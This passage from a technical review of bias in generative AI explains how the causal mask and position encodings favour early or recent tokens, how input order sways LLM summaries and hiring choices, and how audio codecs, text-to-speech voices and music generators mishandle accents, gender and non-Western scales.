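Other changes may be noise, because the categories don't account for statistical uncertainty. The real indirect effect in the drug survey was only 0.2 points, with a margin of error of 0.7. Almost any model result would count as amplifying or reversing an effect that small.

Model size did not consistently influence amplification. The larger Qwen model amplified far fewer effects than the smaller one, but in the Gemma and Llama families the larger and smaller models differed little. Models from the same family usually share much of their design and training data, but their results were no more alike than those of models paired at random (average distance 0.80, compared with 0.76 for random pairs). With so few families, the test could easily miss a real similarity. It also counts DeepSeek-R1 32B and DeepSeek 7B as one family,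 although the 32B model is a distilled model built on a Qwen network.

The baseline is the real world, so an amplified effect could come from the training text or from later tuning. Plečko tested only models with public weights, because running the method on commercial systems would have cost too much. The results therefore do not cover the most capable models.

A follow-up paper, *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026), proposes a system in which the language model does not choose the facts. Suppose an analyst wants invented job applicants for testing an employment service. Copying the statistics of real applicants would also copy any unfair gaps between men and women. The system therefore starts with real population data and removes the effects the analyst considers unfair, such as a direct effect of sex on salary, but it can keep others,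 such as salary differences that come from education. It then draws each applicant's education, job and salary from the adjusted data, and the language model writes only the story around them.

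## How a language model's design favours what comes first

The attention heads that carry gender information in GPT-2 acquire that role in training, but a language model can also be sensitive to a feature because of its fixed design. The clearest example is position, or how early or late a piece of text appears in the input. A job applicant's place in a list has nothing to do with merit, yet it often affects which applicant a model chooses. One possible reason is the causal mask, the rule that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

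### How each layer adds to the first token's influence

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the mask as a map of the routes that information can take through a network. Suppose an input has three tokens. The first attends only to itself, the second divides its attention equally between the first and itself, and the third divides its attention equally among all three. After one layer, the first token therefore supplies 33% of the information in the third token's representation.

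In the second layer, the last token attends to representations that are already mixtures. The second token's is now half first-token information, and its own is a third. The first token's share becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{11}{18} \approx 61\%$$

After three layers it is 79%, while the second token supplies 18% and the last token only 4%. (These figures ignore the connections that skip layers.) The number of routes from token j to token i through L layers is

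$$\binom{L-1+i-j}{i-j}$$

In a three-layer model processing three tokens, information can reach the last token by six routes from the first token, three from the second, and one from itself. No route leads from later tokens back to the first, so its representation never includes information from them.

Wu and colleagues prove that, in a network with bounded weights and no skip connections, the first token's share of the information in later tokens approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. The formula that turns scores into attention weights always gives every permitted position some weight, so each layer moves more first-token information into the later tokens. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows this process but doesn't stop it.

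### What pulls the other way

Two other parts of a transformer favour recent text. Position encodings give the network each token's position, and many weaken attention over distance. ALiBi, which Wu and colleagues call a decay mask, subtracts a fixed amount m from the attention score for every step back, so each step multiplies the attention weight by e⁻ᵐ. The rotary encoding RoPE, used in Llama 3 and Qwen, rotates each token's vectors by an angle that depends on its position. According to Wu and colleagues, this also favours nearby tokens, but much less strongly.

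Skip connections, also called residual connections, carry a token's representation past the attention step and add it to that step's output. Some of the last token's own information therefore passes through each layer without being mixed with information from other tokens.

The table extends the three-token example. It gives the percentage of the last token's information that comes from the first, middle and last tokens, in that order. In the third column, attention halves with each step back. In the fourth, attention is spread equally, but half of each token's representation skips the layer.

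| Layers | Equal attention | Attention halves with distance | Equal attention with skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 33 | 14, 29, 57 | 17, 17, 67 |
| 2 | 61, 28, 11 | 32, 35, 33 | 32, 24, 44 |
| 3 | 79, 18, 4 | 48, 33, 19 | 45, 25, 30 |

With the distance penalty, the last token has the most influence after one layer, the middle token after two and the first token after three. Wu and colleagues calculate that the most influential token lies approximately t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back, where t is the number of layers after the first and m is the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty moves this position towards recent text, and extra layers move it towards the beginning.

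With skip connections, the three-layer network has a U-shaped profile, in which the middle token has the least influence. This resembles the "lost in the middle" problem, in which language models use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at either end. But the U-shape depends on the number of layers. With the same half-and-half mix, the first token would supply more than 99.9% of the information after 30 layers.

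*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) attributes the U-shape to how the network is connected. In its formula, the share of the last token's information that bypasses attention in every layer is (1 − α)ᴴ, where α is the weight of attention in each layer and H is the number of layers. With 24 layers, that share is 8% if α is 0.1 and practically zero if α is 0.5. A deep network therefore stays biased towards the most recent token only if attention makes a small change to each representation in each layer.

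In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured the weight of attention in each layer of ten trained models with 28 to 80 layers. They used these weights to predict how much each position influences the next word, then compared the predictions with the influence they measured. Their error score is the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move to make the predicted profile match the measured one. The error was 0.62 when they ignored skip connections, 0.60 when they gave skip connections a fixed weight of one half, and 0.09 when they used the measured weights.

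For the models with ALiBi, the calculation predicted the profile from the mask, the encoding and the skip connections, without using the content of the text. This is strong evidence that architecture produces position bias, but it doesn't fully separate the effects of design from those of training, because the measured weights come from trained models.

### Testing design and data separately

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of design using small networks made of attention layers and a simple classifier. Each input contained eight labelled items followed by a query item, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. In training, the match was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions. The researchers then measured how much accuracy changed when they moved the match, using 10,000 sequences for each arrangement and averaging the results of five training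 runs.

Deeper networks favoured early positions more, whichever position encoding they used. ALiBi and RoPE both shifted the preference towards later positions, ALiBi more strongly. Since the training data favoured no position, the preference must come from the design or the training method. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between depth and stereotype scores in their small transformers, so a design change that alters sensitivity to position may not affect other biases.

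Training data mattered too. In another experiment, where the right answer was always first or last during training, a two-layer network with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the first position. Networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends, which gave them the U-shaped accuracy of the "lost in the middle" problem. The U-shape did not appear when the training data favoured no position or only one. Herasimchyk and colleagues get a U-shape from skip connections, and Wu and colleagues get one from training data. Both causes could be present in large language models.

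*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) reports how much each position in a ten-word window contributes to predicting the next word, in each layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B. The researchers moved the window through a text one word at a time, so that every word appeared in every position. The pattern of contributions across positions was almost identical for eight texts and a version with the words scrambled (correlations above 0.99). It therefore does not depend on the meaning or grammar of the text in the window, although the models could still have learned it from their training text.

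The measurements seem to contradict Wu and colleagues, because the preference for recent words grew with depth. The last two of the ten positions accounted for 30–40% of the total in early layers and nearly all of it in the final layer. The preference for the first words was strongest in early layers and then declined.

Wu and colleagues trace where information originally came from, while Rahimi and colleagues measure which position holds the information that the prediction uses at each layer. A language model predicts the next word from the representation at the last position, so that position must dominate in the final layer, but by then its representation can contain much information from the beginning of the text.

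### Whose posts reach the summary

In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) tested whether input order affects which groups a summary represents. They used 25 sets of 90 tweets, with 30 each in African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. Seven models summarised each set in five sentences, once with the tweets shuffled and three times with them grouped by dialect, with a different group first each time.

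The researchers scored how similar each summary was to each group's tweets. The fairness gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of the three scores.

| Model | White-aligned first | African-American first | Hispanic-aligned first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| PRIMERA | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
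| Average of all seven | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

On average, the summaries were most similar to whichever group came first. Standard measures of summary quality hardly changed with the order, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

These results are poor evidence about the causal mask. BART, PRIMERA and LED, the three models with the strongest order effects, read their input with an encoder that has no causal mask. A built-in preference for early positions should also appear when the tweets are shuffled, but Olabisi and Agrawal found no notable preference there. Training on news articles, which usually put the most important information first, is another possible cause, but it should also produce a preference when the tweets are shuffled.

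Claude 3 Opus had almost no order effect, but its summaries were slightly closer to the White-aligned tweets and furthest from the African-American ones in every order. Shuffling the tweets cannot remove a difference that doesn't depend on their order. In GPT-3.5, putting the African-American tweets first produced a smaller gap than shuffling did, probably because the order effect offset a similar difference. These differences may be partly stylistic, since a summary in standard English could resemble some dialects more than others even if it represented everyone's opinions equally.

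### Which candidate comes first

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) asked 22 language models to choose the better of two CVs for jobs in 70 professions. One CV in each pair had a man's name and the other a woman's, and each model saw the pair again with the names swapped. Across 30,690 valid answers, the models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time. This preference was significant in 21 of the models, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking preferred the second candidate.

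The models also chose women 56.9% of the time. Measured from an even split, the effect of position was therefore about twice the effect of gender. Rozado does not establish whether either preference comes from the original training data, later training or something else.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a follow-up report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, found that the order effect depends on whether being chosen helps or harms the person. In its tests, 20 models chose between two people in 24 kinds of decision. When being chosen was good for the person, as with a promotion or a mortgage, the models picked the first one 57.2% of the time. Order had little or no effect when being chosen was bad, as with a layoff or an eviction. A general tendency to pick the first person does not explain this difference, because it would also have led the models to lay off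 the first employee more often.

In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) found that the direction of the effect depends on the quality of the options. They sorted CVs into four quality levels and had models compare CVs within each level. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first candidate at the highest level and the second at the other three. Llama 3 8B preferred the first at the top two levels and the second at the bottom two. The pattern also appeared when nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose paint colours for a child's room. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

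A fixed preference for early text cannot explain why the same model would switch from the first candidate to the second. However, the causal mask theory is about how much early text influences the model, which doesn't have to be in the text's favour. If a model gives the first CV more weight, a strong CV in that position could seem stronger and a weak one weaker, which would produce the switch. Yin and colleagues similarly suggest that models compare each option with an implicit standard and exaggerate the difference, but they haven't tested this. The prompt's layout also complicates the link to the theory, because the first tokens usually belong to the instructions and the first candidate is only nearer the beginning than the second.

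Position outweighed gender in this study as well. Choosing between a man and a woman, GPT-4o-mini picked the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time and the woman 54.8% of the time. The 92.8% figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary applicants, because Yin and colleagues deliberately selected similar options whose order affected the choice.

### When order becomes social bias

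Position bias favours a social group only if that group tends to appear in the favoured position. Suppose a model has no preference between men and women but chooses the first of two candidates with probability f, and the man comes first in a fraction q of the pairs. The share of men among those chosen is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\left(q - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(f - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If a model chooses the first candidate 63.5% of the time, Rozado's figure, and men come first in 80% of pairs, it would choose men 58.1% of the time. If men and women came first equally often, it would choose each half the time. An employer could unintentionally create a correlation between gender and position, for example by listing applicants by years of experience. Alphabetical order could do the same for ethnic groups whose surnames tend to start with different letters. In MIT News' *Unpacking the bias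 of large language models*, Wu says that position bias can be "extremely harmful" in tasks such as ranking.

Shuffling breaks the correlation, so over many decisions it removes the part of a group's advantage that comes from order. A single shuffle can still favour one group by chance. If a model relied mainly on the first ten of 90 shuffled tweets, a group that wrote a third of them would usually supply between two and five of those ten. Alternating the groups would give a more even mix, but the developer would need to know which group wrote each post.

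Shuffling also does not ensure that the better candidate wins, because it only makes the unfair advantage random. The Manhattan Institute report recommends averaging several decisions with the candidates in random order, but Yin and colleagues show that this can fail at a temperature of zero, when a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. If a model scores candidate A at 5 and candidate B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first, it will choose A when A is first and B when B is first. The average is then a tie, even though the model scores B higher.

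At a higher temperature, the answers vary, and the weaker preference can show. In an example by Yin and colleagues, random variation of up to 0.4 in the first candidate's score leads the model to choose B 87.5% of the time when B is first and 37.5% when B is second, an average of 62.5%. They ran this kind of test on pairs of colours and found a significant preference in eight of 12 cases. In those cases, the order had been making the models choose an option they otherwise preferred less.

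Assessing each CV separately avoids the effect of candidate order. When Rozado had the models score CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, the difference between men's and women's scores was also negligible. But similar candidates may get the same score, and the employer would then need another way to choose between them.

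## Generated speech and music

Sound has no ready-made units like the words and characters of text, so the developers of an audio generator must choose how to turn sound into numbers. The generator cannot reproduce what those numbers leave out, however much data it learns from.

### How generators represent sound

Many speech generators and some music generators use a neural audio codec, which compresses sound into short numerical codes called tokens. *Do Neural Codecs Generalize?* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the codec's three parts. The encoder converts each slice of the waveform into a list of numbers, the quantizer replaces that list with entries from fixed tables called codebooks, and the decoder rebuilds the waveform from those entries. A generator can learn to predict the entries' index numbers, much as a language model predicts words.

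In many codecs, each codebook encodes the error left by the previous ones. Suppose a slice of sound is just the number 7.3, and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The closest entry is 5, which leaves 2.3. If the second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, the closest entry is 2, so the decoder receives 5 + 2 = 7. The remaining 0.3 is lost unless there is a third codebook. Mimi, a codec for spoken dialogue, has 12.5 slices per second and up to 32 codebooks of 2,048 entries each. With all 32, it uses 4,400 bits per second, compared with 384,000 for uncompressed 16-bit sound at the same sampling rate.

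A codec with a small codebook can lose rare sounds first. Suppose the codebook has only one entry for a vowel that 90% of speakers pronounce at position 0 on some scale and 10% at position 1. Training that minimises the average squared error puts the entry at 0.1, so the error is 0.1 for the majority and 0.9 for the minority. A second entry could remove both errors. These errors therefore depend on the size of the codebook, which is a design choice, and on the mix of voices in the training data.

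Some systems also use a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a voice. Lertpetchpun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Speaker Embedding Phonological Rule Interactions in Accented Speech Synthesis*, found that these numbers also carry much of the accent. They gave the text-to-speech model Kokoro an American voice and changed the pronunciations in its input from American to British, for example by dropping the "r" in "car". An accent classifier's average probability for British English rose only from 3.8% to 17.3%. With a British voice and the same British pronunciations, it was 78.4%. Because the model's weights never changed, this comparison isolates its sensitivity to the embedding, but it doesn't show whether another architecture would separate accent from voice better.

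### A note between two piano keys

Some music systems generate notes instead of sound. In MIDI, the standard digital format for notes, each piano key has a whole number. A pitch with frequency f has the number

$$n = 69 + 12\log_2\frac{f}{440}$$

The A above middle C, at 440 Hz, is note 69, and the next key up, at about 466 Hz, is note 70. A pitch halfway between them, at about 453 Hz, would be 69.5, but note numbers are whole, so software that converts a recording into note numbers has to round it to 69 or 70.

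Rounding pitches to the nearest piano key can erase differences between scales. Western music distinguishes a minor third (three keys up from the starting note) from a major third (four keys up). Some Middle Eastern music also uses a third about halfway between them, which rounding turns into one of the Western two. Even if 30% of the thirds in a collection of recordings are of this middle kind, none of the thirds in the converted training data will be. A generator that copied the converted data perfectly would show no bias amplification relative to that data, but it would have lost a type of interval present in the original recordings, and adding more recordings converted the same way would not restore it.

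MIDI has a separate pitch-bend instruction, but a model whose vocabulary contains only note numbers can't use it. *Who Gets Heard?* (Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) lists distorted ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, among the inauthentic results of music AI. It calls for extending MIDI to non-Western traditions.

Codecs do not have this hard limit, because they compress the waveform itself and can represent a pitch of 453 Hz. They can still be inaccurate, however, and *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (2025) reports that the Descript Audio Codec (DAC) was weak on tonal material. The developers of an improved version expected more data to reduce this weakness, unlike rounding to the nearest key, so they added artificial tones and 32 hours of real tonal audio to its training data.

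### What codecs do to accents

In *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how many codebooks it takes to preserve each speaker trait. They passed recordings through 17 codecs and rebuilt the speech from the first codebook, then the first two, and so on. Other models labelled the speaker's sex, accent and five other traits in each version. A trait counted as preserved once agreement with the labels for the original recording reached 90% of its level with all codebooks in use.

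Representing a speaker's sex took the fewest codebooks. Less common accents, such as Irish and South African English, needed more codebooks than widely represented ones. A generator that used only the first few codebooks might therefore produce clearly male or female voices but reproduce an Irish accent poorly. Lee and colleagues suggest that the codecs' training data contain fewer examples of these accents. However, speakers aged 30 to 60, probably the largest age group in most training sets, needed slightly more codebooks than younger or older speakers, so frequency in the data cannot explain all the differences.

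Mimi's tokens also carry information about gender. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (2026) found that in one codebook, 265 of the 858 tokens in use (31%) occurred only in men's speech or only in women's. In most of the other codebooks, the share was below 10%. Some of this could be chance, since a token that occurs only once can only occur in one gender's speech.

To study the effects of codec design, Lee and colleagues compared pairs of codecs that differ mainly in one respect. FunCodec preserved more information about all seven traits in its early codebooks at 50 slices per second than at 25. This comparison comes closer to isolating a design choice than any other in these speech studies, but both versions have 32 codebooks, so the faster one also uses twice as many bits per second. Across all 17 codecs the pattern reversed, and faster codecs needed a larger share of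 their codebooks to preserve this information, probably because the codecs differ in many other ways. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design comparisons are not fully controlled. They also measured what survives compression rather than what a generator produces.

*CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026) tested nine codecs on the same recordings of speakers with ten English accents. Listeners rated from 1 to 5 how closely the accent in each sample matched that of a reference recording. Average scores ranged from 3.13 for SpeechTokenizer, reduced to two codebooks, to 4.61 for FACodec, compared with 4.68 for the original recordings. The study also tested 15 voice-cloning systems. One of them, CosyVoice 2, was rated more natural than the real recordings (4.43 against 4.05) but scored only 4.10 for accent similarity. The study does not show the effect of architecture, because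 the systems had different training data, or which accents were preserved least well, because it does not report similarity scores for each accent.

Okocha and Grant (2026), in *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, compressed conversations in African-accented English with the codec EnCodec at different bitrates, then transcribed them with the speech recogniser Whisper. The word error rate was 17.3% on the uncompressed recordings, 29.4% at 24 kilobits per second and 37.3% at 3. Heavier compression made the speech harder to recognise, but the study had no comparison group of American or British speakers, so it doesn't show that compression affects African-accented speech more than other speech.

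Part of the loss was reversible. Okocha and Grant adapted DAC by training small added components, equivalent to about 1% of its parameters, on about 35 hours of African-accented speech. The error rate fell from 21.2% to 17.8%, almost the uncompressed level. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the main benchmark gives 29.7%, not 21.2%, for the unadapted codec at the same bitrate. If the improvement is real, much of the loss came from what the codec had learned, not from a fixed limit of its architecture.

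Wang and colleagues instead kept the codec design fixed and changed the training data. They trained one codec on English speech, one on speech in eight languages, and one on those eight languages plus music and other sounds. The English-only codec was the best of the three on eight of nine measures in Spanish and seven of nine in German, although it was trained on neither language. It did much worse on non-speech sounds than the codec trained on them. A codec can therefore generalise well to some kinds of missing data and poorly to others. The training sets also differed in size, and the speech tests used only one reader per language, so they show little about accents.

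None of these studies trains codecs of different designs on the same recordings and compares how well they preserve different accents.

### Which voice Bark assigns

A text generator can describe a mechanic without mentioning gender, but a speech generator has to use some voice. *Who Gets the Mic?* (Puhach, Payberah and Székely, 2025) tested which voices Suno's text-to-speech model Bark uses when the user does not select one.

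The researchers wrote 26 first-person sentences, each about a different stereotypically male or female profession, such as "I work as a developer". A second set of 60 sentences contained words with male or female associations, such as "macho" and "corset". Bark read each sentence ten times, and a classifier labelled the voice as male or female. They also listened to recordings to check the labels, because Bark's output was sometimes incomplete or of low quality.

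Bark used a female voice in about 60% of the recordings for stereotypically female professions and 62% for stereotypically male ones, which is not a statistically significant difference. If each group contained 13 professions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 percentage points, so the test would rule out a strong stereotype but not a modest one. The difference was statistically significant for the gendered words, where the average share of female voices was 65% for words associated with women and 50% for words associated with men.

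Puhach and colleagues also looked for professions that leaned towards one gender, meaning that at least seven of the ten voices were of that gender. Of the 26 professions, eight leaned female and one leaned male. But if Bark chose a female voice at random 60% of the time, regardless of profession, about ten would lean female and one male, so most of these leanings could be chance. "Mechanic" is a possible exception, because it had mostly male voices in two separate runs. "CEO" had mostly female voices in both runs, contrary to the stereotype.

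Whether 60% female voices is a skew depends on the baseline. Most of the neutral texts, such as summaries of encyclopedia articles, were read in a female voice at most 30% of the time. A regression that also included sentences with names estimated the female share for neutral text at 46%. The first-person wording may have increased the share of female voices for every job, just as "at work" and "portrait" changed the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures.

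Bark can use gender information when the text contains it. When the researchers added names such as David and Anna to the profession sentences, the voice matched the gender of the name in 80% of the recordings with female names and 89% of those with male names.

Gendered names in the text affect the gender of the voice Bark generates, partly through the first of the model's three stages, which turns the text into tokens that represent its content. The later stages turn those into codec tokens. A user can also supply a sample of the desired voice, which normally goes to all three stages. A gendered name shifted the estimated probability of a female voice in the expected direction by 10.9 points when the first stage did not receive the sample, and by 5.5 points when it did. The first stage evidently infers gender from the text, and a voice sample partly overrides that inference.

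The experiment shows where in Bark the name has its effect, but not whether the architecture causes it. Like the attention heads in GPT-2, the first stage could have learned the association from its training data. The study tested only one model and did not compare the model's output with the voices in its training recordings.

### Accents in commercial voice services

In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs, on five English accents. They generated 58 samples with the services' ready-made voices, and 250 people each rated voices labelled with their own accent. The listeners did not know this and had to pick the accent from the five options. The table shows how often they picked the labelled accent.

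| Accent on the label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

When listeners disagreed with a voice's accent label, they mostly heard an American or British accent. Ratings of voice quality did not differ significantly between accents, but the ElevenLabs voices labelled as Indian, African or Australian may have scored well because most listeners didn't hear those accents in them.

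In a second test, another 250 people compared recordings of real speakers with cloned versions of the same voices. They rated the accuracy of the cloned accents at 78.5% on average for ElevenLabs and 69% for Speechify, with little variation between accents. ElevenLabs could apparently reproduce an Indian accent reasonably well when it had a recording to copy. The mismatched labels may therefore come from how the company chose or labelled its ready-made voices rather than from a limit in the underlying model. But participants answered different questions in the two tests, so the results are not directly comparable.

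The researchers also interviewed 26 people after playing them clones of their own voices. Several said Speechify had neutralised their accent or given them the wrong one, while some found ElevenLabs had exaggerated it. The paper's title comes from a participant with an Indian accent, who was describing the only Indian voice on a voice assistant.

Michel and colleagues show that the output is skewed, but they cannot isolate the effect of architecture, because both systems are closed and differ in more than their design. Sampler settings may also cause a weak or misplaced accent. *Accent Analogy Guidance* (Cho and Lee, 2026) studies voice cloning across languages, where the speaker's original accent can carry over into the new language. Adjusting the usual guidance settings reduced the accent but generally made the voice less like the speaker's. Adding a guidance term that subtracts an estimate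 of the accent improved this trade-off in four models without retraining.

Accents can also affect the content of a spoken answer. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken comprehension questions correctly when the voice was General American and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent. Since this system is also closed, the result doesn't identify the cause of the gap.

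### Fine-tuning on Hindustani and Turkish music

In *Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation*, Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2025) fine-tuned two generators trained mostly on Western music: MusicGen, a transformer that predicts codec tokens, and Mustango, a diffusion model that can accept chords and beats as input as well as text. In an earlier study, the same team had fine-tuned both models on underrepresented genres, with mixed results.

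The new study used about 209 hours of Hindustani classical music and 157 hours of Turkish makam, a tradition built on a system of melodic modes. The researchers left the original networks unchanged and trained small added networks called adapters. These were convolutional, transformer-based or, in MusicGen only, made of linear layers. The researchers then measured the distance between the generated music and real recordings.

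In MusicGen, the convolutional adapter did best on Hindustani music, with a distance of 10.0, and the transformer adapter did best on makam, with 13.0. In Mustango, the convolutional adapter matched the transformer on Hindustani music (6.4) and did better on makam (8.4). Within each generator, the original network and the fine-tuning music stayed the same, so these comparisons come close to isolating the effect of the adapter's architecture, though not that of the generator's.

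Mehta and colleagues suggest that convolution captures local details, such as the glides between notes in Hindustani music, while attention captures the long melodic development of makam. The evidence is limited. Both traditions have ornaments and long melodic structures, and the researchers chose them partly because their melodic and rhythmic frameworks are similar. The transformer adapter's advantage on makam also disappeared in Mustango.

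Mustango and MusicGen are even harder to compare. Mustango's music was closer to the real recordings by the distance measure, but listeners preferred MusicGen's best version in both traditions. They found Mustango's output more varied but less stable in pitch and rhythm. Mehta and colleagues think this may be because Mustango was trained with chords and beats as inputs but fine-tuned with only text. If so, a design suited to Western music made the model harder to adapt. However, MusicGen generated audio at 32 kHz and Mustango at 16 kHz, which could also have influenced judgements of clarity. There were only two listeners, and the models' original training data differed.

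The listeners judged clarity, pleasantness and freedom from unwanted noise, not whether a piece kept to its raga or makam, so a pleasant melody that had drifted towards the piano scale could have won. Researchers could test for that drift directly by counting how often the generated notes fell between piano keys and comparing the result with the real recordings.

*Bias beyond Borders* (2025) provides a dataset of 73,000 tracks from commercial music generators, in styles from 79 countries, with links to 93,000 real tracks for comparison. Researchers could use it to measure which traditions the generators distort most, but not to separate the effect of architecture from that of training data.
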